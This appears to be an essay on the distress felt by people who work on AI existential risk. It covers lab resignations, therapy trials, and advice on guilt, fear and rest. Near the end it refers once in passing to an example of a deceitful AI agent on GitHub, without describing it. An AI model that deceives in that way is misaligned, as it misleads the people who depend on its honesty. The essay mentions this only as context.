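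### What people gain from it

The work also gives people meaning. Like some of the therapists' patients, Rodriguez felt a high when she first took these risks seriously, partly because the ideas were as interesting as good science fiction. Greenberg said that the sense that they have special knowledge about the fate of the world attracts many people, and that sharing that knowledge can connect them to a community.

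These benefits make it hard to say that the work is bad for people overall. Someone who was lonely and bored before joining the field may feel guilty every weekend and still be happier now. Greenberg's team asked mostly about difficulties, so their survey provides much more information about the guilt than about the happiness. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to compare people's wellbeing before and after they joined.

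The benefits and the strain may also have the same source. People change careers and work hard because they think the problem is enormous and too few people are working on it, and those beliefs also make it difficult to stop working at the end of the day. Someone who has found her purpose, friends and income in one small field would lose all three at once if she left.

### The UK AI Security Institute

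Many people who worry about AI work for governments or AI companies, where they have other reasons for distress. On 22 September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models independently of their developers, had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the situation described intensive testing before each new generation of models and a technology that was spreading and improving faster than expected. 이 (2026) summarised the report for a South Korean newspaper in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*.

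These four people pointed to both the job and the stakes. Their account suggests that distress at the institute has been serious enough to take people away from work, which Greenberg's survey doesn't show for anyone. But "several" employees could be a small or large share of a team, and some people in any demanding workplace take leave for their mental health.

The companies decide when a model is ready for release, so a tester who overlooks something dangerous in a rushed week may feel the harm is her fault, even though she didn't choose the date.

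### Fear, guilt and lost trust among people who left

Other people have responded by resigning. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety, and said his warning was not a "marketing stunt".

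On 5 October, *New York Magazine* published interviews with Coxon and seven other people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) describes the interviews at length. Coxon, who is 27, had worked on making AI more capable and autonomous. At first the job felt much like other mathematical research, and he was content to leave philosophy and strategy to others. Before he resigned, he looked at what the company expected of its next models and realised that he might be truly afraid of them. He pictured a time when people would only have to tell a model to do good research and then leave it to work.

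Fear therefore played a part in his decision but can't fully explain it, because other people share the fear and stay. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted Hieu Pham, who was still working at OpenAI at the time and had written, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

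Coxon's account of his last months suggests that losing trust in Anthropic's plans mattered more. A conversation with the company's head of research about the coming year settled it. Some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and they expected even less from international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously as it approached. In posts quoted by TechSpot, he said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

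Jeff Wu described a similar contrast. He spent six years at OpenAI, partly on a team that studied how to keep AI more intelligent than people under control, and moved to Anthropic in 2024 before leaving that company too. In his telling, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to see its competitors as villains. Both ways of thinking, he said, led to building more powerful AI.

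The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and tried to change it from within. He found that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. He also kept hearing that a company should first gain power and influence and then use them to do good, for example by supporting sensible regulation. He called this a kind of moral debt, because the company takes risks now and promises to make up for them later, and it can keep putting that off as long as it has a competitor.

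David Robinson's reasons for leaving OpenAI included lost trust and overwork. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson led transparency work on the company's safety team and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve major releases. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. The staff moved from one launch to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. If Robinson is right, exhaustion kept the safety team from doing part of its job.

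Guilt is harder to find in these accounts. Coxon said that he didn't want to be part of what the company was doing, but people can refuse to take part in something to avoid feeling guilty later. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February and planned to write poetry, came closer to expressing it. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is to let values govern actions. His fears extended beyond AI, and The Independent quoted him on "a whole series of interconnected crises".

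Some people left for reasons that had little to do with extinction. CNN (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over its plans for advertising. She thought a company could manipulate its users with records of their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, told *New York Magazine* that people debating AI safety tended to jump from present harms such as discrimination to human extinction, passing over the people who would lose their work in between. She wanted the transition to be gentler on those workers.

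Some people were forced to leave. In October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who hear about the dispute may keep their own worries to themselves.

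People don't have to resign to speak, however. Fortune (2026) mentions a joint statement in July by more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic. It also notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger, which suggests that at least one eminent employee felt unable to do so while working there.

These explanations come from people who chose to speak publicly, and someone who resigns has reason to cite the most principled of several motives. A person who is worn out, bored or at odds with a manager can also be sincerely worried about extinction. The eight people in *New York Magazine* may also differ from those who leave quietly. But most of them already knew about the danger when they joined, and some joined because of it, so discovering the risk can't explain why they left. More likely, they changed their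 minds about their employers, or about their chance of influencing them.

The same people described strong reasons to stay. One researcher told Kokotajlo that leaving a lab was like giving up your nationality, because nobody would protect you afterwards. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company made him choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking shares he had already earned. He refused to sign and eventually kept the shares. Coxon thought that working at a lab was a way to cope with feeling powerless, since people who can watch the next model in training feel a little safer. If so, some employees may stay for the same reason other worried people keep checking the news.

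People who leave an AI company can still work on the risk. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, went on to found AVERI, which advocates independent audits of AI companies' safeguards. Coxon had no such plan when he resigned. His first step was to decide that he didn't want to take part, his second was to quit and his third was probably to tell everyone, but he had no idea what he would do after that.

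## Ways to take the risk seriously without carrying all of it

Someone who leaves an AI company over existential risk still has to live with the belief that made them leave. People who have held that belief for years have written a great deal of advice for one another. Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, collected dozens of their posts and warned that what helps one reader may harm another. For example, posts about heroic responsibility may motivate someone who feels helpless but overwhelm someone who already feels responsible for too much. Most of the advice comes from personal experience, and hardly anyone has tested it.

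### Answering for a part of the problem

Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, tells worried people that if the world is destroyed, it won't be their fault. Preventing a catastrophe would take small contributions from many people, and enough of them may never turn up. She works on the problem because she can help reduce the danger, but she thinks it is delusional to believe there must be some way for one person to fix it.

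Elmore also criticises a habit she has noticed in herself, of refusing to live normally while the danger lasts, as if staying upset were a way of fighting it. In her experience, this urgency makes people less useful. Some volunteers lose patience with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They dream instead of making a viral video, which one person could do in a few days. They tell her she can't be taking the problem seriously if her plan needs three to six years. She suspects that many people she knows keep going by telling themselves they only have to hold out for three years, by which time they will have succeeded or died. Some become so exhausted that they start to see an advantage in dying.

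When a reader asked whether everyone should then give up on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, Elmore asked whether the people who talk about that possibility were working on it or just panicking. Her organisation needs patient volunteers, so she has an interest in recommending patience, though she may still be right. Her argument is less helpful to someone who already accepts that she is one of thousands. That person may not blame herself for the outcome but still think that her part takes up every evening. Murphy's fair-share principle would set a limit, but only if she believes it.

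Nate Soares, MIRI's president, addressed that feeling in "Replacing Guilt", a series of blog posts he began in 2015. He keeps the same standard. In a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he writes that people will be judged only by what happens, which sounds as harsh as anything Harry told Hermione. But he argues that guilt doesn't improve what happens. Once people have learned from a mistake, he says, there is "no reason to wrack ourselves with guilt", and they can choose the best action now open to them.

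Soares is suspicious of the word "should". When someone thinks she should be working, he suggests she set the obligation aside and ask what she wants to do, given what she cares about. If she cares about the problem, she still has a reason to work, and she may also notice that she needs to sleep. If a researcher wasted a Tuesday afternoon and felt guilty, she would stay at her desk until midnight to make up for it. On Soares's approach, she would work out that the reason was a skipped lunch, and make sure to eat on Wednesday.

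His method suits people who feel guilty because they believe guilt keeps them working. It may do less for someone like Kaj Sotala, who felt worthless before he had any beliefs about AI. It also offers little comfort if the outcome is bad, since only the outcome counts. Nobody seems to have measured whether the series makes its readers feel less guilty.

### Counting something other than survival

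Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different measure of success in "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022. The title was partly a joke, but he did think humanity was almost certain not to survive, and he knew how hard it is to keep working when doubling the chance of survival would still leave it near zero. So he suggested that people try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. By this measure, researchers who make a serious attempt at the problem, or warn a company that then ignores them, have achieved something even if everyone dies. About survival itself, he advised, "Don't invest all your emotion in a reward you probably won't get."

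Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically. The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a project earns one bit of dignity each time it doubles them:

*dignity gained = log₂ (odds after / odds before)*

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 1.98% doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 66.7%, so each counts as one bit of progress. With 8.2 billion people alive, however, the first increase saves about 80 million expected lives and the second almost 1.4 billion. Measuring progress in bits gives a very pessimistic person a sense of progress that she wouldn't get from the percentages. It usually doesn't change her choices, because the action that raises the odds most from a given starting point also raises the probability most.

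He didn't mean that people should give up. He also warned them against backing a desperate scheme on the grounds that everyone is dead if it fails. A person who makes one convenient assumption tends to make more. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has a 2.7% chance of being the real one.

Luisa Rodriguez's approach sounds similar. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that she feels sad about the futures in which nothing could have helped, lets go of them, and acts as if she lives in one where her work can make a difference. Yudkowsky's warning mostly doesn't apply to her, because she isn't pretending that any particular plan will work. If an action makes no difference in the hopeless futures, she can judge it by what it does in the others, as long as she remembers how likely those others are.

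*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short explanation for LessWrong readers, describes the trap Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid. Someone who cares about humanity's survival but sees no decent chance of securing it will often do nothing. She may lie in bed, depressed, or spend a large tech salary on short-term pleasures. A goal she can make progress on today could get her working again.

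Other readers found the post crushing, and one said it had brought them to tears. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), called the framing "demotivating and depressing", although he recognised that other minds work differently. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player looks for her "outs", the few ways she could still win, and plays to make them possible. Ladish thought the two strategies were much the same, but "dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient who was at peace and no longer fighting. The LessWrong writer TurnTrout objected to the gloom, and denied that a person who expects a terrible future is obliged to be miserable.

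The post's effect on readers probably depended on what they already believed. It gave those who expected humanity to lose a reason to carry on. But a reader who admired Yudkowsky and thought the chance of survival was 60% learned that the best-known person in the field saw almost no hope.

People can judge their own success without predicting whether humanity will survive. Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay", another post in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, defines victory as having done the best one could with what one had. Sabien admits that extinction would still be a tragedy, but with this definition it would no longer destroy a person's sense of who she is. The weak point is the word "best", because someone who thinks she could always have worked another hour will fail by this standard every day.

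### Choosing how much fear to feel

Rodriguez asked Spencer Greenberg how much anxiety would be proportionate to a risk of extinction. He answered with a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychologist who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy, in which you choose how much fear to feel by setting a dial. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted them to feel no fear at all, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez had just said that she was still drawn to constant fear as the correct response to the facts. When Greenberg asked where she would set the dial, she said most of the way down, but not to zero.

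The question works because it separates the size of the danger from the usefulness of the fear. A person can keep the same estimate of the risk and still decide that lying awake does nobody any good. But people can't adjust their fear at will, and someone who decides that hers is too high may then also feel that she is failing to calm down.

Therapists often try to reduce a fear by asking the patient to weigh the evidence for it. Greenberg gives the example of someone who concludes that a friend no longer likes them because the friend hasn't answered a text. Listing the evidence on both sides often makes such a person feel better. Greenberg thinks the same exercise is "really unhelpful" for most people who fear existential risks, because they have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If a therapist tells them to look again, they may think the therapist is politely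 calling them silly. Someone who already compares forecasts until two in the morning would also be doing more of the same checking.

The exercise can still help with other beliefs, such as beliefs about moral obligation, which a therapist can question without having an opinion about AI. When Rodriguez described her guilt, Greenberg asked whether she had broken a moral standard, and whether everyone who could make a difference was obliged to work 80 hours a week.

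Greenberg recommends acceptance as a way to handle the fear. He means that people stop telling themselves "this can't be happening", though they can still try to prevent it. He compares them to a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving if she does everything right. She can accept that she may die and still take every treatment. If she insists that everything will be fine, she may neglect the treatment, and the thought that she may die will keep coming back as she tries to push it away.

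Greenberg admits that this state is hard to grasp, so he also compares it to a bank balance. Someone who lost $3,000 of his $10,000 to fraud feels sick whenever he sees the remaining $7,000, while someone who had $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall is delighted with the same balance. Acceptance means getting used to the lower balance sooner. The comparison is weaker for AI, because the bank customer knows what he has lost. A person who gets used to the idea that everyone will die by 2030 could be grieving the loss of years she will in fact live through. She has to accept that she doesn't know what will happen, which some people find harder than accepting bad news.

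Rest also takes some planning. Greenberg points out that Olympic athletes schedule days off even if they care only about winning. One therapist who works with people in these circles admits to feeling that having energy left at the end of the day is a moral error. But someone who uses up her energy as soon as she recovers it always has little in reserve, so a bad week can exhaust her.

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. People who work on AI need more than that, so he suggests they choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. They can stop watching for danger between readings once they trust that anything important will reach them. He also suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. A common mistake is to replace it with useful work, which doesn't meet the need for rest.

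The athlete's argument justifies only as much rest as improves performance. Greenberg offers a second reason to rest. People value friendship, pleasure and family for their own sake, and they also value helping strangers. He tries to balance these values without giving any automatic priority. He can do this easily because he doesn't believe in objective moral truths. A person who thinks Singer is right about morality can't adopt Greenberg's outlook just because it would make her happier.

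### What trials of therapy have found

Two kinds of therapy come up repeatedly in this advice. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to test frightening beliefs and to change habits that sustain a fear, such as avoidance and checking. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which grew out of CBT, teaches people to notice a painful thought without arguing with it or obeying it, and to act on their values while the thought is still there.

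Randomised trials support both CBT and ACT. In 2018, Joseph Carpenter and colleagues combined 41 trials that compared CBT with a placebo in 2,843 patients with anxiety and related disorders. On average, CBT improved the main symptoms by 0.56 standard deviations more than the placebo did, so the typical treated patient did better than about 71% of the placebo group. In 2015, Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 trials of ACT in 1,821 patients with a range of mental and physical problems. ACT outperformed control conditions by an average of 0.57 standard deviations and did not differ significantly from established treatments such as CBT.

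No one appears to have published a trial of a therapy for fear of an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence may come from people who have had cancer and fear that it will return. Their fear is realistic, so a therapist can't relieve it by showing that the danger is imaginary. In 2019 Nina Tauber and colleagues combined 23 controlled trials of psychological treatments for this fear and found an average effect size of 0.33, smaller than for anxiety disorders. Traditional CBT, which focuses on what people think, had an effect size of 0.24, while newer forms, which focus on how people relate to their thoughts, had one of 0.42. That fits Greenberg's preference for acceptance over weighing the evidence. But the comparison is imperfect, because cancer survivors can get scan results and don't usually believe that they have a duty to cure everyone else.

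### Work, company and therapists who know the subject

Greenberg thinks people who feel hopeless often assume they must answer a philosophical question before they can act, when it can help just to start doing things. Therapists call this behavioural activation. A depressed patient lists activities she used to enjoy, predicts how much she will enjoy each one now, does it, and compares the result with her prediction. Usually she enjoys it more than she expected. David Richards and colleagues published a British trial of 440 depressed adults in 2016, in which this treatment worked about as well as CBT, even though less highly trained staff delivered it.

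Starting work on AI risk can have a similar effect, as some of Greenberg's survey respondents found. But behavioural activation involves doing things people find rewarding, and some may not find a job in AI safety rewarding.

One person left a career working with children after effective altruists convinced them that the movement needed them. They became unhappy and unproductive for years, then tried to go back and found that they could no longer do the old job as well. They said they would pay about a third of their net worth to undo it all, and they wished somebody had encouraged them to try a small project alongside their existing life first. That is sensible advice for anyone who hopes a new job will cure their dread, because a small project is much easier to quit than a career.

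People can also get help without changing jobs. The charity Rethink Wellbeing runs an online programme called the CBT Lab for people trying to do a lot of good. About half a dozen participants meet each week for 90 minutes with a trained volunteer and practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) techniques between meetings. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) gives results for 48 of the 59 people who started that year's main programme. After 12 weeks, their wellbeing rose by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and their productivity by the equivalent of eight hours a week.

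Of those eight hours, 2.7 were extra time worked, and the other 5.2 come from participants' own judgement that they were getting about 19% more done in each hour. The 11 missing people had dropped out or hadn't answered the final questionnaire. If none of them improved, the average gain in wellbeing falls from 1 point to 0.8.

The lack of an untreated group is harder to allow for. People tend to join a programme like this when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt better three months later anyway. In its call for applications for the coming winter, Rethink Wellbeing (2026) says that its results are "not causal estimates". It has now supported more than 230 people and submitted a paper to a journal. According to the trial's registration, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (Rethink Wellbeing, 2024), participants chose their own version of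 the programme and the organisers excluded anyone in an acute crisis, so the results don't cover the people in the worst state.

The programme is free apart from a refundable deposit, and the general evidence for CBT is good, so it seems reasonable for an unhappy researcher to try it. It takes four or five hours a week for several weeks. She may also benefit from being in a group of people who don't find her fears strange, though a questionnaire about productivity wouldn't measure that.

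People who worry about AI risk can have trouble finding a therapist who doesn't think they're strange. One person who went to a therapist about AI gave up after two sessions of blank looks. Rethink Wellbeing says that very few therapists know much about effective altruism. A therapist who knows the subject doesn't need it explained and won't mistake a common belief in these circles for a delusion. But one who shares a patient's beliefs may also share their blind spots, and be slow to ask whether the patient was frightened before hearing about AI. An outsider who is willing to listen could be just as good, particularly for guilt, insomnia or trouble at work.

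Friends and relatives who think AI risk is nonsense can still be a comfort. Greenberg suggests talking to them about the feeling rather than the facts. Almost anyone who loves the speaker can sympathize with "My work frightens me, and I can't stop thinking about it," even if they would argue with a forecast.

### Keeping a normal life

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is quite likely, but in *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) he tells people to live fairly normally anyway. He says they should still save, have children if they want them, and start businesses. They shouldn't run up debts they expect never to repay, because even the shortest forecasts leave enough time for those debts to cause them trouble. He allows some adjustments, such as bringing forward the things they most want to do. But he doubts that living only for pleasure would work for more than about a year, after which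 it would feel empty and the person would dread the future.

He had seen people around him wreck their plans over an earlier prediction. It had spread through a small group and, as one of them later admitted, made little sense. He also argues that someone with savings, friends and good health can help more if an opportunity comes.

Some of the advice is dated. Mowshowitz treated it as plausible that AI would level off and change little within a lifetime. One reader who had meant to send the post to a newly frightened friend decided that it no longer fitted the situation. In a later comment that appears to be his own, Mowshowitz says that he no longer endorses every detail and that the post needs an update. But the central advice depends only on a fair chance that people will still be alive and need money, friends and a home, so it can apply even if AI doesn't level off.

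*A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes moving between a slow world, in which there is always more time, and a fast one that will last less than ten years. The writer calls the slow world a form of denial, but can bear the fast one for only minutes or hours before recoiling, as if from ice water. Mowshowitz is more forgiving of people who shut the risk out of their daily lives. He thinks they miss some chances to help, but also avoid despair, financial ruin and badly judged attempts to save the world.

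### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

Valentine (2025), a co-founder of CFAR, suggested in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people on LessWrong should stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025. This was a gentler version of the diagnosis Valentine had made earlier, when telling frightened readers to "get sober". The danger might only seem to get worse every year, like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine also thought that two decades of scaring people into action had left many of them exhausted and had possibly sped up AI.

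The main objection was to the date. One commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the decisive period to be around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of their recorded predictions. One of the people behind the forecast "AI 2027" replied that the forecast had been honest, but that he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, which still left at least an even chance that nothing decisive would have happened by January. Another commenter pointed out that a delay is little evidence of how dangerous the technology will be when it comes. A third thought people should do the reverse of what was proposed, resting now and working harder as the danger gets closer.

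Thirteen months remain, but the condition already looks unlikely to hold. One participant expected language models to stall before 2028, and so far they have kept improving. In 2025, few people outside the field had heard of anything like Christiano's example of the deceitful agent on GitHub. Alarm has also grown, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Valentine predicted it would grow whether or not the danger did.

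Valentine kept asking the commenters what they would expect to see if distress, rather than evidence, were driving the forecasts. Most of them instead said what would make them expect AI later. A worried person could still use the idea privately by writing down her estimate, what would lower it, and a date to revisit it. If those things happen and her estimate doesn't change, fear may be driving it. Setting a date also gives her a reason to leave the question alone until then.

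### Whether calm makes people complacent

Many people resist this advice because they don't want to feel better. Rodriguez (2026), introducing her conversation with Greenberg, says that if the world is on fire, feeling calm can seem like a sign that you haven't taken it in. She also believed that fear and guilt made her work harder. Greenberg conceded that harsh self-criticism often produces results, which is why people are afraid to give it up. He suggested trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small tasks where little would be lost if those motives didn't work.

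The little evidence available suggests that people can become calmer without losing interest. In Rethink Wellbeing's 2024 programme, one participant in five felt more committed to effective altruism afterwards and none felt less committed, though people who drifted away may not have answered. In a small Swedish trial (Lindhe and colleagues, 2023), people distressed about climate change became less depressed and stressed after online CBT, with no sign that they did less for the climate. One person who replied to Valentine had worked 50 to 70 hours a week for years in fairly good spirits, and expected to work about as hard if AI were 15 years further off.

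Calm could have a different effect on people who have never done anything about the risk. A frightening message can prompt someone to sign a petition, but if she relaxes first, she may never sign it. Advice that helps an exhausted researcher may therefore not be good advice for the public. The researcher can check for complacency by looking at what she does. If she still finishes an experiment by the date she planned, sleeping well isn't a sign that she has become complacent.

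### What people who deliver the argument can do

People who write and speak about the risk can make it easier or harder to bear. An effective altruist who posts as tcelferact found titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" so upsetting that they made the movement's forum harder to use. The poster suspected that anxious people sometimes try, without realising it, to make others anxious too, and asked writers to have a good answer, before publishing something pessimistic, to the question of what they want readers to do. Yudkowsky's 2023 letter to *Time* did this. Although it was harrowing, it asked readers to support particular political measures.

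Two people replied that truth has to come first when it conflicts with readers' feelings. tcelferact had already said that nobody should censor a realistic assessment, so they disagreed less than it seemed. A writer can leave a bleak estimate unchanged and add a paragraph about what to do. Another participant suggested labels that would let overwhelmed readers filter out pessimistic posts. tcelferact was wary of that too, because people who hide only the bad news will end up with a false picture.

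The two aims do conflict when a writer knows of nothing useful to suggest. Suggesting a token action would then be a small lie, and readers who noticed would trust the rest less. Karnofsky handled this honestly by saying he didn't know which actions would help. When there is something worth doing, writers should explain why they think it would work, because doubting that an action will work seems to hold people back more than doubting that they can do it. Writers can also say how much is enough, as in "Phone your representative once this month," so that readers know when they have finished.

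People who write about AI risk compete for attention with everyone else warning of a disaster. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* describes people with crisis fatigue, who will pay attention to a new danger only if it is plausible, would be enormous and isn't inevitable. The last condition gives even very worried writers a reason not to sound more certain of doom than they are. Greenberg thinks anyone who is certain is overconfident anyway.

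In private, there is often no need to make the case for AI risk. Mowshowitz wouldn't lie to a dying grandmother who asked him whether there was a heaven, but he thinks it would be cruel to raise the subject if she hadn't. He treats AI the same way, and asks whether the person would want to know and whether knowing would change any decision they have to make. He wouldn't hide the risk from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not grow up.
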